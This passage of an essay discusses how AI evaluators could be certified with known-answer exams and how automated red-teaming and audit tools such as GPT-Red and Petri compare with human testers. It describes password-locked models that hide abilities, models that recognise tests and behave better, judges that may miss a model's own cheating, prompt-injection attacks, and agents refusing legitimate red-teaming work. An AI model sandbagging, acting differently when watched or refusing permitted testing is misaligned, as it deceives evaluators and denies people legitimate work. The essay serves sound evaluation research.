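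Progress since then has been slow. A group led by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work in June 2026 on a code of ethics and a framework of skills. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists certification or registration among the questions the group has yet to explore. Registration means assessing the skills someone already has against a professional standard. In September, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), the field still had no agreed framework of skills and no professional body to uphold standards. Auditing is due to come first. Firms mostly train their own auditors, because the available courses are expensive and of little practical use.

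UKAS is developing accreditation for organisations that certify companies' systems for managing AI, but a company with excellent procedures can still employ testers who miss obvious faults. None of these EU and UK provisions requires an evaluator to find faults in a model.

### An examination with known answers

Examiners could use known-answer models to ask exactly that. A candidate might get a model, a set of tasks, a scaffold, a token budget and three hours. She would have to estimate the best score the model could reach, give the probability that it has an ability the first results don't show, and list what she would try with another week.

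The examiners would prepare three sorts of case. In some, they would hide one of the model's abilities behind a password. In others, they would leave the model alone but spoil the test, perhaps by cutting off the instructions or switching off the setting that preserves the model's earlier reasoning. In the rest, the model would be weak and the test sound. The candidate wouldn't know which sort she had.

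The examination needs the weak models because a candidate could otherwise pass by reporting that every model hid something. These models have to count towards the result, unlike the secure machines in OSAI.

The marking should also reward honest doubt, which the sandbagging game's rules did not. One method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a candidate gives and the truth. The truth counts as 1 if the ability is there and 0 if it isn't, and lower scores are better. If the ability isn't there, a candidate who says 90% scores 0.81, one who says 60% scores 0.36, and one who says 50% scores 0.25, as she would in every case. Over many cases, a candidate does best by stating what she believes.

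A candidate's estimate of the best possible score is harder to mark, because the true maximum may be higher than the examiners' own best result. A candidate who beats that result should get full marks, and the examiners should correct their answer.

A right verdict can come from bad reasoning. An examiner should therefore watch the candidate work, or review a recording, and rate the investigation as a whole. A checklist of steps would be worse, because it might penalise experts, as checklists have in medicine. The examiner should rate the work before learning whether the verdict was right, so that a lucky guess doesn't raise the rating. If the ratings often disagree with the accuracy of the verdicts, the organisers will need to find out which better predicts how candidates do on later models.

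All candidates would need the same access to the models they test. In the sandbagging game, permission to train the models helped the team identify Cedar, although the team hadn't become much more skilled in the meantime. An examination that gives broad access could similarly make mediocre candidates look excellent, so the certificate should state what access they had. Passing with permission to train a model is weak evidence that someone can test one through an ordinary customer account.

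### How many models each candidate would need

One model per candidate would be far too few if case specificity is as strong in testing AI as in medicine. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in educational testing, estimates how reliability grows as an examination gets longer. If one case has reliability r, then n similar cases have reliability

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The reliability of one case is roughly the correlation between candidates' scores on that case and another of the same kind. The Spearman-Brown formula fits the figures for medicine's OSCE quite well. A one-hour exam has a reliability of 0.54, so a two-hour exam should have a reliability of 2 × 0.54 / 1.54, or 0.70, which matches the published figure.

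Suppose a single model has a reliability of only 0.15. Using 23 models raises the reliability to (23 × 0.15) / (1 + 22 × 0.15) = 3.45 / 4.3 ≈ 0.80, the usual minimum in medicine. If a single model has a reliability of 0.30, ten are enough.

| Models per candidate | Reliability if one model has 0.15 | Reliability if one model has 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
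| 23 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Both starting figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the reliability of a single case in probing AI models. Whether an examination is practical depends heavily on that reliability, since a candidate would need to investigate four models if it is 0.50 but 76 if it is 0.05. The organisers could measure it with a pilot in which 40 evaluators each investigate the same ten models. At three hours a model, the pilot would take 1,200 hours of evaluators' time, which would be worth spending to avoid basing a certificate on a guess.

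At three hours each, testing 23 models would take 69 hours, or nearly nine working days, and testing ten would take about four days. Both are long for an examination, though candidates could spread the work over several months. Allowing the 20 business days per model that the EU's code suggests for a real evaluation would not be feasible, since 23 models would take 460 business days.

The cases therefore have to be short, which limits what they can test. In three hours a candidate can read transcripts, find a fault in the set-up and decide what to try first. She can't show that she would keep making small changes after two weeks without success, so that kind of persistence is better judged at work.

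More cases also don't help if they are all of the wrong kind. An examination with 23 password-locked models might reliably measure skill with password-locked models but predict little about whether a candidate would notice that a token budget was too small.

### Old models and practised candidates

One objection is that the examination would soon be out of date. A candidate who passed in October 2025 by giving the accepted view of token budgets would have kept her certificate even though her answer would have been wrong within weeks.

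Expiry dates can partly address the problem of certificates going out of date as models change. OffSec's OSCP+ lapses after three years unless the holder renews it, for example by passing another examination. If the leading models change every three months, there would be 12 generations in that time. One year would be more sensible for AI evaluators, perhaps with a one-day retest on recent models.

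Some skills would stay current for longer. Instructions that break off in the middle look much the same whichever model receives them, so examiners could keep using old models to test whether candidates spot such faults. Separate certificates for finding faults and for improving a model's performance could then have different expiry dates. They would also suit what Kahneman and Klein called fractionated expertise, where professionals are expert in some of their tasks but not in others.

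Candidates will also study the examination instead of the work. Training companies would quickly learn that one correct solution is often enough to bring out a password-locked ability, and would teach everyone to start there. This would be partly useful, because the same step is worth trying on real models. But it would be a problem if candidates learned to recognise traces that only examiners leave, such as a slight clumsiness in altered models.

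The best protection is a large and varied collection. If the organisers had 200 models and gave each candidate 23 at random, two candidates would have fewer than three in common on average. But a red team of three or four people made only five models for the sandbagging game, so making 200 would be a big job even for several institutes working together. Spoiled set-ups take much less work to make, because one model can appear with dozens of different faults. The organisers could also use real mistakes from past evaluations, as long as nobody has published them.

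### Who would be the examiners?

Experienced evaluators are scarce, and those who judge the first candidates would themselves be uncertified. This is less of a problem for cases with known answers than it was for the script concordance test, where a panel's opinion was the only standard. An examiner who knows the answer can see that a candidate's verdict is wrong without being the better evaluator. The people who build the cases need technical skill, but they can check their work by using the password or repairing the fault.

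The overall ratings still require expert judgement. The examiners could first take the examination themselves, on models prepared by others, alongside a few capable programmers who had never tested a model. If the examiners did clearly better, there would be some reason to trust both them and the examination. If they did no better, either the cases would not be testing what makes the examiners good, or the examiners would be less skilled than people thought. The organisers would have to find out which was true before they certified anyone.

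### Self-taught evaluators

Several of the red-teamers of 2022 came from outside the field, and a certificate could keep such people out. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a similar danger on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*. He says there will be few new companies if they have to meet "14 impossibly high technical standards" before they can sell anything.

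A practical examination may be fairer to self-taught people than the present system. OSCP+ has no entry requirements, so anyone who passes the exam gets the certificate. A gifted amateur who wants to test models for a regulator currently has to show a PhD, publications or years of experience, or know somebody who will vouch for her.

Money could still be a barrier. OffSec's course for AI red-teamers starts at $1,749, according to OffSec's *AI-300*. UK AISI paid $10 an attempt with a budget of 50 million tokens. At that price, an examination with 30 attempts at each of 23 advanced models would cost $6,900 per candidate to run. Smaller models and token budgets would reduce that cost, and a government that wanted more evaluators could pay the fees.

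The certificate also shouldn't be compulsory for everyone. A regulator could require it only of the person who signs a report that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and let that person hire anyone to help. Amateurs who can break models quickly could then still be employed without a certificate.

### Teams and supervised work

Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations for Microsoft's AI red team, calls AI security "a team sport" in the same podcast. A team may need a chemist to judge answers, but that chemist might fail an exam that also tests work on scaffolds. Even if everyone on a team had passed the exam, there might still be nobody who understands chemistry.

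Organisers could deal with this by examining whole teams as well. A team could work through two or three longer cases, dividing the work as it normally would. Its accreditation would have to lapse when enough members left, perhaps three from a team of six, since a firm can keep its name after the people who were examined have gone. The accreditation would also need to be for particular kinds of test, such as chemical or security tests, because the UK government was probably right that firms' services vary too much for one general standard.

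Even a good examination only shows what people can do while someone is watching. To check their everyday work, a developer or regulator could occasionally send an accredited team a known-answer model as if it were a normal job. The team would agree to this in advance without knowing when such models would arrive. Evaluators would then have a reason to suspect a trap behind every low score, and low scores deserve roughly that much suspicion anyway. Because a team might recognise an altered model, a deliberately spoiled test set-up would often make a better trap.

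New evaluators could meanwhile work under supervision, as trainee doctors do. After passing the examination, a new evaluator might read transcripts alone but need a senior colleague's agreement before reporting that a model lacked an ability. The colleague could give her more responsibility after seeing how she handled several evaluations, including how long she persisted when nothing worked. This would bring back some of medicine's problems, because in such a small field her supervisor may also be a friend or a future employer. The disguised models would provide some protection, because a lenient supervisor can't change whether she found the fault.

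## Can machines acquire the skill without anyone writing it down?

A new evaluator under supervision learns partly by watching colleagues and partly by finding out when she is wrong. Machine-learning systems also learn from examples and feedback, so people may be able to automate an evaluator's skill without first writing it down.

Earlier software could not do tasks that people perform without being able to explain how, because a programmer had to state every step the computer would take. The economist David Autor named this obstacle after Polanyi in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He wrote that computer scientists were trying to overcome it with machines that learn from human examples and infer the rules people apply without understanding them. He still called the difficulty of automating work that needs common sense and creativity "immense", eight years before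 ChatGPT appeared.

A trained model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions, so the skill stays tacit, although anyone who has the file can copy it. Goldberg's formulas also imitated clinicians who never had to explain themselves, but each formula had only 11 weights, which anybody could look at.

If P14's employer wanted a model with his knack for breaking other models, it wouldn't need his reasons, but somebody would still have to be able to tell which attacks had worked. A driving examiner similarly has to be able to tell whether a candidate has driven well.

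### Learning to red-team by reward

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that learned red-teaming in this way. It specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something a model will read, such as an email. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack other models in many simulated situations. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

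People wrote down what GPT-Red could control in each situation and what counted as a success, but GPT-Red learned how to succeed from rewards. It presumably began as a language model that had read plenty of red-teamers' posts, but the training seems to have added to what it learned from them. On ten new scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 working from a prompt, and used fewer tokens. An early version also discovered a class of attack that was new to OpenAI.

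### People against programs

OpenAI also had GPT-Red and human red-teamers attack GPT-5.1 in situations unlike those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, and the people in 13%. The announcement doesn't state how much time or how many attempts each side had. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that such details matter because automated attacks often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do, and because open competitions attract many beginners, which makes the average entrant a poor stand-in for an expert. If every attempt has a 0.2% chance of working, a program that makes 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once about 86% of the time, while a person who makes ten will do so about 2% of the time.

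An older comparison has a similar weakness. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of a practice site between February 2024 and March 2025, against models that are now out of date. Users who automated at least part of an attack solved the challenge 69.5% of the time, and the rest solved it 47.6% of the time. But people who can automate an attack may already be more skilled. The researchers also started by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so they may have counted some persistent manual work as automated.

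Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts, while manual ones averaged eight. In one session, a program failed 613 times before it succeeded, and Mulla and colleagues think a person would have given up after a few dozen. Red-teamers describe persistence as part of their craft, but it may be the easiest part to automate, because a program doesn't get bored or respond to a boss's hints that the defenders should win.

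People who succeeded without automation took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for those who used it. People have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes, so this difference doesn't establish that human intuition is quicker.

*AIRTBench* (2025), which includes some of the same challenges, tested AI agents working alone. The agents solved in minutes what took people hours or days, with comparable success rates. Three of the models solved a challenge that only 6% of people solved. Mulla and colleagues timed people from first attempt to success, including breaks. If the human times in *AIRTBench* were measured the same way, they include sleep and other time away from the challenges.

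Comparisons in ordinary computer security used stronger human opponents. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that the best AI agent scored enough points to rank second among the top ten human teams, for $96 in model fees, and that advanced agents could beat most teams while taking about a fifth of the time. Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, reports that purpose-built agents could outperform most of the professionals testing the same live company network, at a much lower cost. Breaking into a network is a different job from breaking a model's defences, but both give quick and clear feedback.

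Agents can also refuse to set up legitimate tests, which human testers mostly don't do. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a red-teaming agent that sometimes refused because the model running it classified the tester's aim as harmful. Nobody had formally compared that agent with expert red-teamers.

### An automated audit

It is easy to tell whether a prompt injection has worked, but harder to tell whether a model has flattered a user too much, so automated audits of such behaviour need a grader as well as an attacker. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, supplies both. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and in 2026 handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies would see its results as neutral.

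Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes how an audit works. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model will flatter a user who is having a manic episode. She describes the situation in a paragraph, or picks one of the more than 170 descriptions that come with the tool. A language model called the auditor then invents the user, writes the target model's standing instructions, and talks to the target for up to 30 turns, making up the output of any tools the target tries to use. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else.

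Another model, the judge, reads the transcript, scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 qualities, such as flattery, and writes a reason that cites particular messages. The researcher sorts the transcripts by score and reads the most worrying ones. Work that used to take far longer might now take her minutes, because she no longer has to build a fake company with fake emails by hand.

She still has to decide what is worth testing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that most of the work of writing scenarios is thinking up possible behaviours and situations. One good idea was to check whether models that report a company's wrongdoing would also report something harmless, such as a sweet-maker putting sugar in its sweets, and some did. Anthropic has since released Bloom, which generates a set of tests for any behaviour a researcher names, so machines can now do part of this work too.

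People also found faults in the audits that the tool had missed. Many models recognise a test and may behave better because of it. Anthropic's staff read transcripts, noticed the auditor doing things no real user would do, and rewrote the scenarios. They also added a model that checks each message for realism before the target receives it. The median reduction in how often Claude models said they were in a test was 21.7% with the rewriting alone, 37.2% with the checker alone, and 47.3% with both.

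As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which looked like better behaviour. It took staff reading the transcripts to find a likelier explanation. They had buried the temptations among so much routine material that some models never came across them, so the lower score was at least partly an artifact.

### Research taste

The written guides to elicitation give little help with choosing which idea to try next. AI researchers call a similar skill research taste, and many have assumed that people acquire it only through years of practice. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them.

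The researchers wrote eight research tasks, such as improving a model's training data. The model under test chose the experiments, and the same second model always wrote the code, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task on the same terms, without AI help in designing experiments.

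For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing the model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This figure covers seven of the eight tasks because the model refused one. An average run by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

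GPT-4, released in 2023, scored only 0.03 on the same scale. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn think developers may not have been training for research taste, which may have improved as a by-product of general ability.

They also ran a test of foresight, similar to the one that would settle whether P14's snap judgements are any good. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asked them to predict the scores. The best models closed about half the gap between guessing that the next score will equal the last one and making the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. No experts took the test, so it doesn't show whether they would have predicted better.

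The tasks suited machines in one respect, because every experiment quickly produced a reliable score. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and left the model to work out whether it was making progress. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. An evaluator improving a scaffold has a score to work with, but one deciding whether to believe that score is closer to the position of a model that can't see the scoring method.

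The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The experts showed the kind of care that Checkhov taught the Glasgow physicists, but their habit fits in one sentence, so somebody could add it to the model's instructions and see whether that helps.

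Models did less well on another test of taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. Answers were judged against other researchers' opinions, and a proposal they rejected might have worked. Still, predicting what colleagues will find worthwhile is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, and the models had acquired little of it.

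Machines seem to learn best under much the same conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for people, so judging that a model lacks an ability is hard for them too. Developers could use models whose abilities are already known to train another model to make that judgement, but that model might learn to recognise only abilities that people had hidden on purpose.

### Microsoft's case for human testers

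Microsoft's AI red team has tested more than 100 products and relies heavily on its own automated tools. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) still argue against using such tools to remove people from the work. They give three main reasons, some of which have held up better than others.

Of the reasons for needing human testers, subject expertise has weakened the most. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could judge whether an answer contained hate speech but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Agents have since outperformed most of the security professionals they were compared with. In medicine, even the old models in Bean and colleagues' experiment did well when they had the full description. Marking someone else's answer is a slightly different skill from giving a good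 one, and none of these results covers chemical or biological weapons. But this reason depends on what models can't do, so it gets weaker as they improve.

Models can learn some cultural knowledge. For example, a model can learn to spot a Dutch insult that a tester who speaks no Dutch may miss. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that one model's English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. They also want people from different cultures to help redefine what counts as harm, which takes more than knowledge. A model could give P17 the law on cannabis in both of his countries, but he would still have to decide which law his test should follow.

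Emotional intelligence divides in a similar way. Bullwinkel and colleagues were testing how chatbots reply to people in distress, including people who have lost a loved one. A model might come to predict better than most testers whether a reply will comfort a grieving person, and researchers could check its predictions by asking grieving people. None of the comparisons of people and machines described here tested this. The red team also asks its members whether an output makes them uncomfortable. A model could learn to predict their answers too, but if the standard is what people find acceptable, somebody has to keep asking them, because that changes.

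The red team also relies on people to rank risks, define new kinds of harm and design attacks on whole systems. Ranking risks and defining harms depend on what people care about, but designing such attacks is an ability, and GPT-Red has some of it. After practising on a simulation, it attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent and achieved all three of its aims, including cancelling a customer's order.

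### Who checks the judge?

An organisation that uses a model as the judge of its transcripts needs to know how often that judge is wrong. Reading only the flagged transcripts won't reveal the faults it missed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain a serious fault, and the judge flags 40, of which 30 are faulty. An evaluator who reads all 40 will find the ten false alarms, but not the 20 missed faults. If she also reads 100 of the other 960 at random, she should find about two of those faults, provided she can recognise them herself, which takes the skill the judge was supposed to replace.

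This matters more for faults that depend on what a test's designers intended than for clear-cut questions, such as whether a model refused.

A judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it is judging. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* used an auditor built on Opus 5.5 to detect cheating, and people confirmed every case it flagged. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5, which may well be correct, since it also flagged none from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But if Opus 5.5 cheated in a way that it did not recognise as cheating, this auditor would be the most likely to miss it.

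Using models from different companies is a partial remedy. *Petri 2.0* used two auditors, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This should even out the quirks of any one company's models, much as adding examiners does in medicine. It can't correct a mistake that all three judges make, and companies train their models on much of the same text. Testers also sometimes have little choice of models. In one study that Help Net Security describes, the same Chinese model served as both attacker and judge because the most heavily safety-trained models refused the work.

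A model trained against an automated attacker may still be vulnerable to someone who attacks it differently. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is a real improvement, but the figure mainly measures how well the model resists the attacker that helped to train it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* found that challenges that are hard for agents can be manageable for people, and the reverse, which is a good reason to keep using both. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and outside red-teamers.

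### Skills that people stop practising

Security testers often start learning in hacking competitions, where AI agents can now solve many of the puzzles. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a dispute among the players. Some regard getting an AI agent to solve a puzzle as a skill in its own right, while others call it counterfeit because it skips "the struggle that forges tacit knowledge". Even if using an agent is a skill that wins competitions, players who rely on one may not learn what they would by solving the puzzles themselves.

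Evaluators could lose skill in the same way. A beginner who reads hundreds of ordinary transcripts learns what ordinary looks like, and so can notice what is odd. If she joins an institute where a judge picks the worst 20 transcripts from every 1,000, she will see almost only odd ones. Experienced colleagues can check the judge because they learned before it existed, but after a few years most of them may have left. Nobody has measured whether this is happening to evaluators, though weapons designers described something similar after a pause in testing.

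If agents find weaknesses faster and more cheaply than people do, an institute needs only a few people who can find them quickly. It has a much stronger reason to preserve the ability to tell a real result from an artifact, because models still seem to be weaker at this and people need it to check the models.

Every evaluator could help preserve the skill by reading a few randomly chosen transcripts each week and writing down her verdict before looking at the judge's. Six transcripts of 10,000 words each would take her about four hours. Where the two verdicts differ, she could repair the suspected fault and run the task again to learn whether she or the judge was right. The institute would also have a running estimate of how often its judge is wrong.
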